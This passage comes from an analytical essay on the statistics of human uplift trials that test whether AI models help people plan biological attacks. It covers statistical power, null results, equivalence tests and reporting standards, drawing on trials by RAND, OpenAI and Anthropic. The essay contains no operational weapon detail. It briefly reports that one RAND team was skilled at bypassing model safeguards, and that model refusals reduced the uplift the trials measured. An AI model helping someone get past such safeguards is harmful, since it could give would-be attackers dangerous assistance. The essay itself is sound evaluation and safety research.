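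| Two arms of 25 | 50 | 0.81 SDs |
| Two arms of 75 | 150 | 0.46 SDs |

The table leaves out switching from a success-or-failure outcome to a graded score, because the gain depends on how hard success is. Suppose people succeed when their skill passes a level that 6.6% of the control arm reaches. Doubling the success rate then corresponds to raising everyone's skill by 0.39 SDs. If graders could measure that skill directly, about 105 people per arm would be enough to detect the change, instead of the 320 needed when counting successes. A graded score provides this gain only if it reflects the skill that leads to success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length, which can easily happen with a written plan.

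Baseline adjustment means testing people beforehand and allowing for their starting scores in the comparison. If the correlation between the baseline and the final score is r, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variation, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of people needed. Good baselines can be hard to find. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, prior biology experience did not predict success at growing cells. A non-verbal reasoning test did, with the odds of success 1.9 times as high for each additional standard deviation. We estimate that this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.34 with the underlying skill, which would reduce the number of participants needed by only about 11%. The researchers gave this test at the end of the study, too late for a true baseline. A short practice task without the model would probably predict performance better.

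Giving each person several tasks also helps, with the diminishing returns described earlier. Having everyone work both with and without the model can help more, because lasting differences between people cancel out. Under the assumptions in the table, a trial with 20 people who each work in both conditions can detect a smaller effect than one with 50 people split between two arms. However, even if researchers vary the order and use different tasks, people may still use what they learned from the model when they later work without it, which would hide part of the uplift.

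## Null results offered as evidence of safety

Suppose a developer's trial finds no statistically significant uplift, and the developer presents this as a reason to think its model is safe. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The trial found no significant uplift.
2. If the model gave people dangerous uplift, the trial would have found it.
3. So the model does not give people dangerous uplift.

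Readers can usually check the first premise. The second is a claim about statistical power, which the null result does not support. The developer has to argue for it separately, by stating how much uplift would be dangerous and how likely the trial was to detect that much. The developer also has to address the trial's design, because a trial can miss uplift if the model refused to answer or participants had too little time, and recruiting more people would not fix either problem.

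No trial is certain to detect a real effect, so a null result can only make it more probable that a model is safe. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that its model gives dangerous uplift at 20%, and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. We calculate that if the trial had 80% power to detect dangerous uplift, a null result should lower that chance to about 5%. With 30% power the chance would fall only to about 16%, and with 10% power only to about 19%.

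### RAND's red-team study

RAND, an American research institute, published one of the earliest uplift trials in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) gave teams of three people seven weeks, and up to 80 hours each, to plan a hypothetical attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a plan that was very weak on either measure would score low overall.

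Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" the capability frontier of the models they tested.

Unlike many later developers, they addressed power, writing that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points. From the scores they published for each team, we calculate a 95% interval for the difference from −1.25 to 0.80 points. Comparing only teams that had the same scenario gives a similar interval, from about −1.4 to 1.0. A measured difference of 1.0 would have been close to the edge of significance, so the study would have detected a true difference of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 points.

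Mouton and colleagues thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. We calculate that a measured difference of 0.22 would need about 16 times as many teams to reach significance in a two-sided test, and that a trial would need about 33 times as many to have 80% power to detect a true difference of that size.

The plans' absolute scores are more reassuring than the p-value. The internet-only teams' plans averaged 3.5, and an extra 0.8 points would have raised that to 4.3. A plan needed at least 7 on the experts' scale to be satisfactory, and no team reached that, with or without a model.

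However, one of the two models refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it went back to ordinary searching. The null result therefore partly reflects the safeguards of 2023 and is weak evidence about what the same model could do for someone who could reliably bypass them.

The researchers tried to examine this by adding a team skilled at bypassing safeguards. That team scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. However, its plan skipped the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. From the chat logs, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the team's result came from careful reading of scientific papers, not from the model. Two other added teams, whose members knew little about biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. Differences this large between teams are why 12 teams gave such a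 wide interval.

Near the end of their report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's newsletter item about the study, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), was less careful. It presented the null result as suggesting that current language models "do not increase the operational risk" of a biological attack.

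Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted similar wording from RAND's press release and thought it probably overstated the findings of a study in which people only wrote plans. He also pointed out that the same difference in scores could have been significant with many more participants. But the difference favoured the teams without a model, so a significant result would have suggested that the models made plans worse.

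By contrast, in a paper RAND published in December 2025, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. They based this on their own conversations with the models, not on a trial, so they did not measure what other people could do with the answers. Their paper and the one by Mouton and colleagues could both be right, since the later one dealt with newer models. Mouton and colleagues had warned that they did not know how far the task was beyond the abilities of the 2023 models.

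### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI published its GPT-4 study in the same month as RAND's. It randomly assigned 25 of its 50 experts and 25 of its 50 students to use GPT-4, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone did five tasks, and graders scored the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness. Students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher.

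OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. A null result cannot establish the upper limit implied by "at most", which has to come from the upper end of the confidence interval.

The lack of significance also depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI compared the arms separately for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 92% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05.

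To prevent such false alarms, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. If it corrected for all 50, the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.001, which greatly reduces power. We calculate that one of OpenAI's one-sided tests, with 25 people per arm, has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.71 standard deviations at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.001, the effect has to be about 1.17 standard deviations for the same power.

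In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based much of his criticism on this footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unplanned comparisons, while OpenAI had one obvious question, which was whether the model made people more accurate. In his view, the study should have worried readers, but news coverage presented it as reassuring.

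Marcus is right that a single question chosen in advance needs no correction. But total accuracy may not have been that question, because OpenAI measured five outcomes and did not name a main one. Choosing total accuracy after seeing the data would bring back some of the problem the correction is meant to solve. A reasonable compromise would have been to test total accuracy once among experts and once among students, with a threshold of 0.025 for each. The footnote does not show whether the result would have met that threshold.

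Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that on all five tasks, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coin flips landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so a few unusually able people in one arm could tilt every comparison. If the differences on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, we calculate that the probability of all five favoring GPT-4 by chance would be about 1 in 6.

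He also highlights one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. That is a fourfold difference, but we calculate a two-sided p-value of 0.35 and a 95% interval for the ratio from about 0.5 to 33. A result this uncertain warrants the larger follow-up study that Marcus asked for, with a single test registered in advance.

The footnote allows a rough estimate of the interval for accuracy. If it refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, and the uncorrected one-sided p-value was just below 0.05, we calculate that the standard error was about 0.52 points and the 90% interval ran from about 0 to 1.8 points. If the p-value was lower, the interval was narrower. To defend the phrase "at most a mild uplift", OpenAI would have to show that a gain near the top of this interval would still be mild. It wrote that it did not yet know what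 level of increased access to information would be dangerous.

Elsewhere in its account, OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes" and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. It had kept the sample small partly because of the cost and partly to limit the number of people exposed to dangerous information. It also in effect rejected the second premise of the argument for reassurance, stressing that conventional significance tests aim to prevent false positives, although false negatives could be "much more costly" in this setting.

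Several features of the design could also have hidden uplift. Students used the ordinary version of GPT-4, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal. Some participants with access to the model never used it, which narrows the measured difference between the two arms. As Walsh points out, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, so a person who had learned a lot could score about the same as one who had learned nothing.

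Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 gives no results from the company's trial with novices, so readers can't check even the first premise.

### Equivalence tests

A developer that wants to show that uplift is small can use an equivalence test. It first sets the largest uplift it would tolerate, called the margin. It then assumes that the true uplift is at least that large, and rejects this assumption only if the entire uncertainty interval for uplift is below the margin. Only the upper end of the interval matters for clearing a model, so the developer can use a one-sided 95% upper limit.

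The two studies from January 2024 give very different results on such a test. By our calculation, the upper limit is about 0.6 points for RAND's study and could be as high as 1.8 points for accuracy among the experts in OpenAI's study. If both studies had fixed a margin of 1 point in advance, RAND's would have passed and OpenAI's would almost certainly have failed. For OpenAI's upper limit to be below 1, the standard error would have to be less than about 0.07 points, which is implausibly small with 25 people per arm.

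We chose the 1-point margin only as an illustration, and a point means different things on the two scales. A margin chosen after the results are known also offers little protection against bias. Still, the comparison shows that RAND's null result, from 12 teams, is better evidence of low uplift than OpenAI's null result for experts, which came from a larger sample. This is because RAND's estimate was slightly negative, while OpenAI's was clearly positive.

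The number of people an equivalence test needs depends on the margin and on how much the model really helps. The table shows our calculations of how many people each arm needs for an 80% chance of passing, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Largest tolerable gain | If the model adds nothing | If it adds 5 points | If it adds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 6 | 8 | 14 |
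| 15 points | 14 | 29 | 112 |
| 10 points | 29 | 112 | Should not pass |

If the control group averages 25%, a gain of 25 points doubles the score. Ten people per arm are therefore enough to show that a nearly useless model does not double people's scores, but too few to rule out a gain of 15 points. If the model adds 10 points, even 100 people per arm are not quite enough to rule out a gain of 15. A trial needs many more people to show that a model is acceptable if the model helps somewhat than if it does nothing.

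Choosing the margin is harder than the statistics, because someone has to decide how much help with a written plan would translate into real danger. Anthropic has tried to do this by setting numerical thresholds before its trials. Those thresholds could serve as margins, but in decisions such as the one on Sonnet 4, Anthropic compared its estimates with them directly and did not require the whole uncertainty interval to fall below them.

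### Which mistake costs more

The conventional error rates, 5% for a false alarm and 20% for a missed effect, imply that a false alarm is the more serious mistake. This makes sense when the main worry is that journals will publish too many spurious findings, but in a misuse trial a missed danger could contribute to many deaths.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model raises scores by 0.8 standard deviations, and that missing it is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With 25 people per arm, a conventional two-sided 5% test would miss a dangerous model about 19% of the time and raise a false alarm for about 2.5% of harmless models. We calculate that the threshold with the lowest expected loss would miss a dangerous model only 2% of the time but raise a false alarm for 21% of harmless models. Its expected loss is about 70% lower than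 the conventional test's.

The result depends on our assumptions. If both mistakes were equally bad, the best threshold would be slightly stricter than the conventional one. A more cautious threshold can't make up for a lack of data. If the trial had only ten people per arm, the best threshold would raise a false alarm for just over half of harmless models, and the developer might do better to skip the trial and apply the safeguards.

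The choice of test also determines who bears the burden of proof. The default assumption in a significance test is that the model makes no difference, so people who suspect danger need strong evidence to overturn it. An equivalence test shifts that burden to the developer, because the default assumption is that the uplift is too large. This shift is reasonable because the developer decides how many people to recruit and usually holds the data.

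Requiring an equivalence test also gives the developer a reason to recruit more people, because a smaller trial makes even a harmless model more likely to fail. If a null result is enough to clear a model, a smaller trial makes it more likely that a dangerous model will pass.

This burden should not be too heavy. If the margin is very small, no affordable trial could clear any model, and developers would have little reason to run one. Unnecessary safeguards also do harm, for example when they block legitimate questions from biologists. Anthropic's rules for ASL-3 were a workable compromise, because they required stronger protections when the evidence was unclear but still allowed the company to release the model.

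### No successes among ten people

In Anthropic's scenario trial for Claude Mythos Preview, none of the ten biologists wrote a plan that graders judged "both highly uplifted and likely to succeed".

This does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If each person independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

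upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.26

The trial is therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. For larger groups, dividing 3 by the number of people gives nearly the same bound as the exact calculation. The next table shows how slowly the bound falls as the group grows.

| People or teams, none successful | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
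| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to Anthropic's later scenario trial for Mythos 5, in which experts found critical gaps in all five teams' plans. In RAND's study, 11 of the 15 teams had a model. None of those 11 wrote a satisfactory plan, which gives an upper bound of about 24% on their success rate.

Anthropic described no control arm for the Mythos Preview trial, but this bound holds without one. A model cannot raise the success rate by more than the rate itself, so 26 percentage points is also the most it could have added.

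The bound applies only to people like those ten, working under the same conditions and judged by the same standard. Professional virologists might succeed more often, and so might the same biologists if they had several months instead of 16 hours.

Anthropic's decision to look for a single outstanding plan was still sensible, because a large benefit to a few people can barely change the average. Suppose a model adds 50 points to the scores of 2% of users and nothing to the rest. The mean rises by one point. If scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 15 points, we calculate that a trial would need about 3,900 people per arm to detect that rise with 80% power. There is about an 82% chance that a group of ten would include none of the people who benefit, so looking for the best plan in a group that small would usually miss them too.

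OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, as well as comparing averages. Marcus objected that the cut-off was arbitrary and discarded information, but he shared the concern that even one malicious expert who gets past the remaining obstacles could do enormous harm. Counting high scores addresses that concern more directly than a mean does, but it needs more participants because few people score that high.

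### Supporting evidence and generous tests

Developers can reply that they rarely rely on a null result alone. Anthropic also used automated tests and red-teaming by more than a dozen experts when it concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, the level for novel weapons. The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided to treat the ratings as a meaningful sign of CB-2 capability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave it a 4. No expert gave it a 4, and the median rating was 2.

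This is fairly strong evidence against the possibility that Anthropic chose to look for. If a third of all such experts would give the model a 4, we calculate that a panel of 13 would have only about a 0.5% chance of containing no 4s. The panel could easily have missed a smaller share, since the 95% upper bound on the share of experts who would give a 4 is about 21%.

In both the red-teaming and the scenario trial, the model also tended to elaborate on flawed ideas without challenging them. This shared weakness is more informative than two null results would be, because it helps explain why the plans failed. But both exercises relied on experts' judgements and used an early version of the model, so they could miss the same dangers. If two independent exercises each have a 50% chance of revealing a dangerous model, both will miss it 25% of the time. That rises to 50%, the same as for one exercise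 alone, if they always fail together.

Other evidence can also outweigh a model's poor result in a human trial. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability on two long virology tasks and on a test with images. Anthropic did not cite the model's failures in human trials as evidence that it posed no risk involving known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards against that risk.

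A second reply is that developers can make a test generous to the model. If people fail even with a version that never refuses, they should also fail with the version that the public gets. This argument applies best to the Mythos Preview trial, where participants had web search, up to 16 hours and a model without safeguards. It applies partly to OpenAI's experts, who had a version that answered dangerous questions and were given some training in how to use it, but had only five hours and no browsing or data-analysis tools. It does not apply to OpenAI's students or to RAND's teams, who faced ordinary safeguards.

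Even a small trial can rule out a very large effect. If Mythos Preview enabled half of all biologists with doctorates to write a workable plan, a trial of ten such biologists would produce no successes only about once in a thousand times. Ruling out an effect that large is useful, and a developer could fairly report it. But the same trial would probably also produce no successes if the model enabled only one biologist in twenty.

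## What proposals ask developers to report

Readers could judge most null results if developers published seven things about each trial: the number of people in each arm, the reason for that number, the measured effect with its interval, the statistical test, the outcomes planned in advance, any people left out of the analysis, and the power or minimum detectable effect. Several groups have proposed reporting standards for AI evaluations since March 2025, but most of their detailed advice concerns benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model attempts without human participants. Only a checklist from medicine covers all seven items.

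### Standards for benchmarks

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed proposal. They consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in system cards. A reviewer scores each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0. Version 1, from August 2025, appears to be the latest. McCaslin and colleagues caution that meeting the criteria is not enough for an uplift trial.

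To earn half a point for uncertainty, a developer must give a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval and state the interval's level, for example 95%. The full point also requires the number of times the developer ran the test. The unexplained ± in the Claude 4 trial would not meet this standard. If people took the same test for comparison, the developer must say how many. It must also say which results would have led it to rate the model as riskier and, for the full point, whether it had registered those conditions in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

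One of the standard's illustrative conditions is a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points". A rule like this needs to allow for uncertainty, because if a model's true effect were exactly 30 points, a trial of any size would measure less than that about half the time.

The criteria would need two changes to work for uplift trials. First, they would have to require an interval around the difference between two scores, which is what an uplift trial measures, and not just around each score. Readers can't reliably judge a difference by checking whether two intervals overlap. By our calculation, two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the means differ by about 3.9 times the standard error of one mean, but in a large trial the difference is already significant at about 2.8 times.

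Second, the developer should state what kind of variation the interval covers. In one of STREAM's examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The example gives a standard deviation of 8.2% between runs, which by our calculation would produce almost exactly that interval. The interval therefore shows how much the score might change if the same model took the same test again. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from a Canadian government department, proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals", but there the interval is the range of scores expected with a different set of similar questions. In an uplift trial, the interval should show how much the result might change with different people.

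Other government guidance also focuses on benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026 on a draft that covers only automated benchmarks. However, NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, lists human uplift studies as a type of evaluation.

Developers' reporting on benchmarks was uneven before STREAM appeared. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Each developer had used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results. Unlike the other two, it left out human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's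 chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Reed and colleagues assessed only three reports. They left out uplift trials because STREAM, the standard they applied, does not cover them. They had also helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

### Advice that covers uplift trials

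McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice on uplift trials in an appendix, based on interviews with people who had run them. They want developers to say which effects a trial had "sufficient power to show" and which it could have missed, especially if a tight budget kept the sample small. Developers should also report how they recruited participants, what AI training they gave them, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how they tried to stop the control arm from using AI. The advice has no separate item for arm sizes or uncertainty intervals.

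The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, explicitly covers uplift trials in its brief *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The brief sorts information into three tiers: what developers can tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts and agencies, and what they should keep private. The public tier includes participants' expertise, the method of analysis, and the study's limitations, among them "the statistical power of the study". It does not mention the number of participants or uncertainty intervals.

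In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum marks the items that a developer might reasonably withhold because of what an evaluation found, such as its main findings. Limitations are not among them, so a developer following the brief would normally disclose low power whatever the result. But the developer could meet this requirement with a sentence as vague as "Our sample was small", from which readers couldn't judge whether the trial could have detected a doubling of scores.

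The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift trials private or within trusted networks. It does not say whether arm sizes count as detailed methods, so a developer could cite the brief to justify either publishing or withholding them. However, it reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, and developers usually use null results to support such claims.

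McCaslin and colleagues also refer developers to standards from medicine, including CONSORT 2025, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers who follow it explain how they chose the sample size and what assumptions they used in the calculation. They list the outcomes they planned to measure and describe any later changes. They report how many people in each group were assigned, lost, excluded and analysed. For each outcome, they give the estimated effect and its precision, usually as a 95% interval.

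CONSORT applies to reports of finished trials, and a companion checklist, SPIRIT, covers the plan researchers write before they start. McCaslin and colleagues also list ICH E9, statistical guidance for trials of new medicines. Under its 2019 addendum, researchers should define exactly which effect they want to estimate. In an uplift trial, this could be the effect of having access to a model or of using it, and the two differ if some people in the model arm never use the model.

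The table compares the proposals.

| Item | STREAM criteria (benchmarks only) | STREAM's provisional advice (uplift trials) | Frontier Model Forum's public tier (includes uplift trials) | CONSORT 2025 (randomised trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per arm | Total number in any human comparison group | No | No | Yes |
| Reason for sample size | No | No | No | Yes |
| Effect with interval | Interval for each score, not for the difference | No | No | Yes |
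| Test used | No | No | In general terms, as "analysis methodology" | Yes |
| Planned outcomes | Thresholds, and whether registered | Refers to registration guidelines | Research question only | Yes |
| Exclusions | No | Notable cases of people breaking the rules | No | Yes |
| Power or minimum detectable effect | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, as a limitation | Yes, in the sample size calculation |

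CONSORT was designed for medical trials, but most of its statistical items apply unchanged to uplift trials. Hong and colleagues, who registered their trial in advance, reported most of them.

The checklist would not fix a badly designed trial, though good reporting would at least let outsiders find the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues note the same limit in STREAM, which assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a deeply flawed evaluation.

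Researchers who run uplift trials seem to worry less about statistical estimation than about other problems. In the May 2026 version of their interview study, Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties their 16 interviewees described by the kind of validity they threaten. They leave out statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the data support a claim about an effect, because the interviewees' difficulties were about defining, isolating and generalising effects "rather than statistical estimation".

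This is reasonable for a study of what practitioners reported, but it does not show that the statistics of uplift trials are sound. The typical study the practitioners discussed was several times larger than Anthropic's. A researcher with 110 participants can reasonably worry first about whether the task is realistic, but with ten participants, chance is a problem however realistic the task is.

One interviewee complained that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Another recommended estimating the size of an effect rather than only testing its direction. That is also the main change that Anthropic's "significantly better" results need.

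### What the law requires

Some laws require developers to evaluate their models or publish the results, but none appears to require any of the seven items. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations of the most capable models. They also cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require public reporting of safety evaluations. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

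The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter includes human uplift studies among its evaluation methods. Signatories promise scientific rigour, including internal validity, which means that a result reflects a real effect and not a fault in the test. A developer could hardly show this for an uplift trial without arm sizes and intervals, but the Code sets no minimum sample size or power. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, so a developer could satisfy the Code and still omit these numbers from its public system card.

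### A minimum report for one trial

The seven items would fit in a short table. The table below applies them to the Mythos Preview virology trial and adds a row for the results in each arm.

| Item | What the card supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | – |
| Reason for sample size | – | A power calculation, or a statement that cost or recruitment set the limit |
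| Planned outcome | Mean critical failures, with an average below 1.8 treated as notable | A threshold for the difference between arms |
| Result in each arm | Means of 4.3 and 6.6 critical failures in the two model arms | The control arm's mean, except in a chart, and the standard deviations |
| Effect with interval | "Significantly better" than the control arm | The size of the difference and its interval |
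| Test used | – | The name of the test and the p-value |
| Exclusions | One size for each arm | Separate numbers for people who started, dropped out and counted in the analysis |
| Minimum detectable effect | – | About 3.7 critical failures between Mythos Preview and the control arm, by our calculation |

For our figure in the last row, we assumed a standard deviation of 2.5 failures in both arms, the largest value consistent with the published details for Mythos Preview.

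With the missing numbers, Anthropic could have reported the main comparison in one line. Under the same assumption, if the control arm had averaged 8 critical failures, the line would be "3.7 fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview (95% interval 1.1 to 6.4)". Readers would see that the model probably helped, but that it could have prevented as few as about one failure or as many as about six.

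Anthropic's card gives only the mean number of critical failures for Mythos Preview. Reporting an uncertainty interval as well would have strengthened the conclusion that the model missed the threshold of 1.8. By our calculation, the 95% interval for the mean is no wider than about 2.7 to 5.9. The whole interval is above the threshold, so chance variation between participants is unlikely to explain the result.

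### Cost, speed and secrecy

Cost is the most obvious objection to asking for better trials. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that a well-powered uplift trial costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. SecureBio develops benchmarks and wrote the post to defend them, but it also calls uplift trials the stronger evidence. It regards only Active Site's trial, by Hong and colleagues, as large enough so far. That trial still had low power, so even a large budget does not guarantee a precise answer.

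SecureBio's estimate is for trials in real laboratories, and trials in which people only write plans should cost much less. In one of STREAM's invented examples, experts earn $200 an hour. At that rate, 16 hours would cost $3,200 per person, and we calculate that fees for the 28 people in the Mythos Preview virology trial would come to about $90,000. Fees would be $160,000 for a trial with 25 people in each of two arms, and $480,000 with 75 in each. Recruitment, grading and security would add to this, perhaps substantially. A company deciding whether to release a frontier model could still afford these sums, but finding 150 suitable biologists might be a bigger obstacle than the money.

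Cost is a much weaker objection to better reporting of the trials that developers already run than to larger arms, a fresh control arm for each model or a second grader for every plan. Defining a ± takes a few words, and the developer already knows how many people were in each arm. Calculating an interval from the data takes a few minutes, as does calculating the minimum detectable effect before the trial. Registering a plan with a government institute takes somewhat longer, mainly because the developer has to settle the outcomes and the analysis first, which it ought to do anyway.

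Developers may also leave out these details because including them makes a result less reassuring. "No significant uplift" sounds better than "no significant uplift, in a trial that would probably have missed a 50% improvement". A developer that voluntarily reports its minimum detectable effect may look less careful than a competitor that omits it, which is a good argument for requiring all developers to report it.

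Speed is a more serious problem. Paskov and colleagues note that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years, and that researchers cannot rerun it on a new model as they can a benchmark. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat a large laboratory trial once a year, but not for every release. This limits the number of large trials, but developers can still report small ones properly. An older trial that found dangerous uplift can also remain useful, because a more capable model probably gives at least as much, but a null result becomes less reassuring with every new release.

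SecureBio suggests using occasional large trials to find benchmarks that predict uplift, then running those benchmarks on each new model. For example, researchers could study where participants failed and check whether a newer model avoids the same mistakes. This is a promising way to get more out of an expensive trial, but the link between benchmark scores and uplift would need evidence. Anthropic has run its virology protocol trial for five models. We calculate that with five models, the correlation between a benchmark and the measured uplift would have to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant. The noise in such small trials would make a correlation that high unlikely even if the benchmark were a good predictor.

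The third objection is that details may help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit sensitive information without losing credit if they share it with an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators can tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, methods for bypassing safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data, but not sample sizes, intervals or power calculations.

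Whether to publish the size of the effect is harder to decide, because announcing that a model greatly improves people's plans could help attackers choose which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer may keep most details private once a model has crossed a capability threshold. That could justify reporting a large effect only to a government institute, but not hiding the precision of a null result. However, Anthropic has already published uplift ratios as high as 2.53.

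### Pooling trials across developers

Developers could also learn more from small trials by combining them. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for organisations to share a library of standard tasks, which one interviewee thought would bring "huge economies of scale". The control arm is the easiest part to share, because the people in it don't use any developer's model.

If four developers each run a separate trial with ten people using their model and ten controls, each trial has a minimum detectable effect of about 1.32 standard deviations. If they run the trials together and compare each model with all 40 controls, we calculate that this falls to about 1.0 with no extra participants. A developer working alone would need about 17 people per arm to match that. Adding more controls would help little, because each model arm would still have only ten people. Even with unlimited controls,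 the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.9 standard deviations.

A shared control group works only if everyone does the same task at about the same time, under the same conditions and with the same graders. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of 40 controls has a standard error of about 2.4 points, half that of the mean of ten. But if those 40 people happened to be unusually able, all four models compared with them would look less dangerous than they are. Rival companies might also be reluctant to show each other their tasks and rubrics, so a government institute or another independent body would probably have to run the trial.

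Pooling the model arms as well would estimate more precisely how much current models help on average, but a developer needs to know how much its own model helps. Averaging one dangerous model with three harmless ones could hide the danger. The pooled estimate would be more useful for judging what help to expect from future models, or as a starting point for analysing a small trial of a new one.

Researchers could try to pool developers' finished trials, but they would need the mean, standard deviation and size of every arm, on comparable scales. They would also need the unpublished trials. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published because of proprietary or security concerns. If developers publish reassuring results more readily than alarming ones, a pooled estimate could be precise and still understate uplift. Registering every trial before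 it starts, even confidentially, would at least allow someone to count the unpublished ones.
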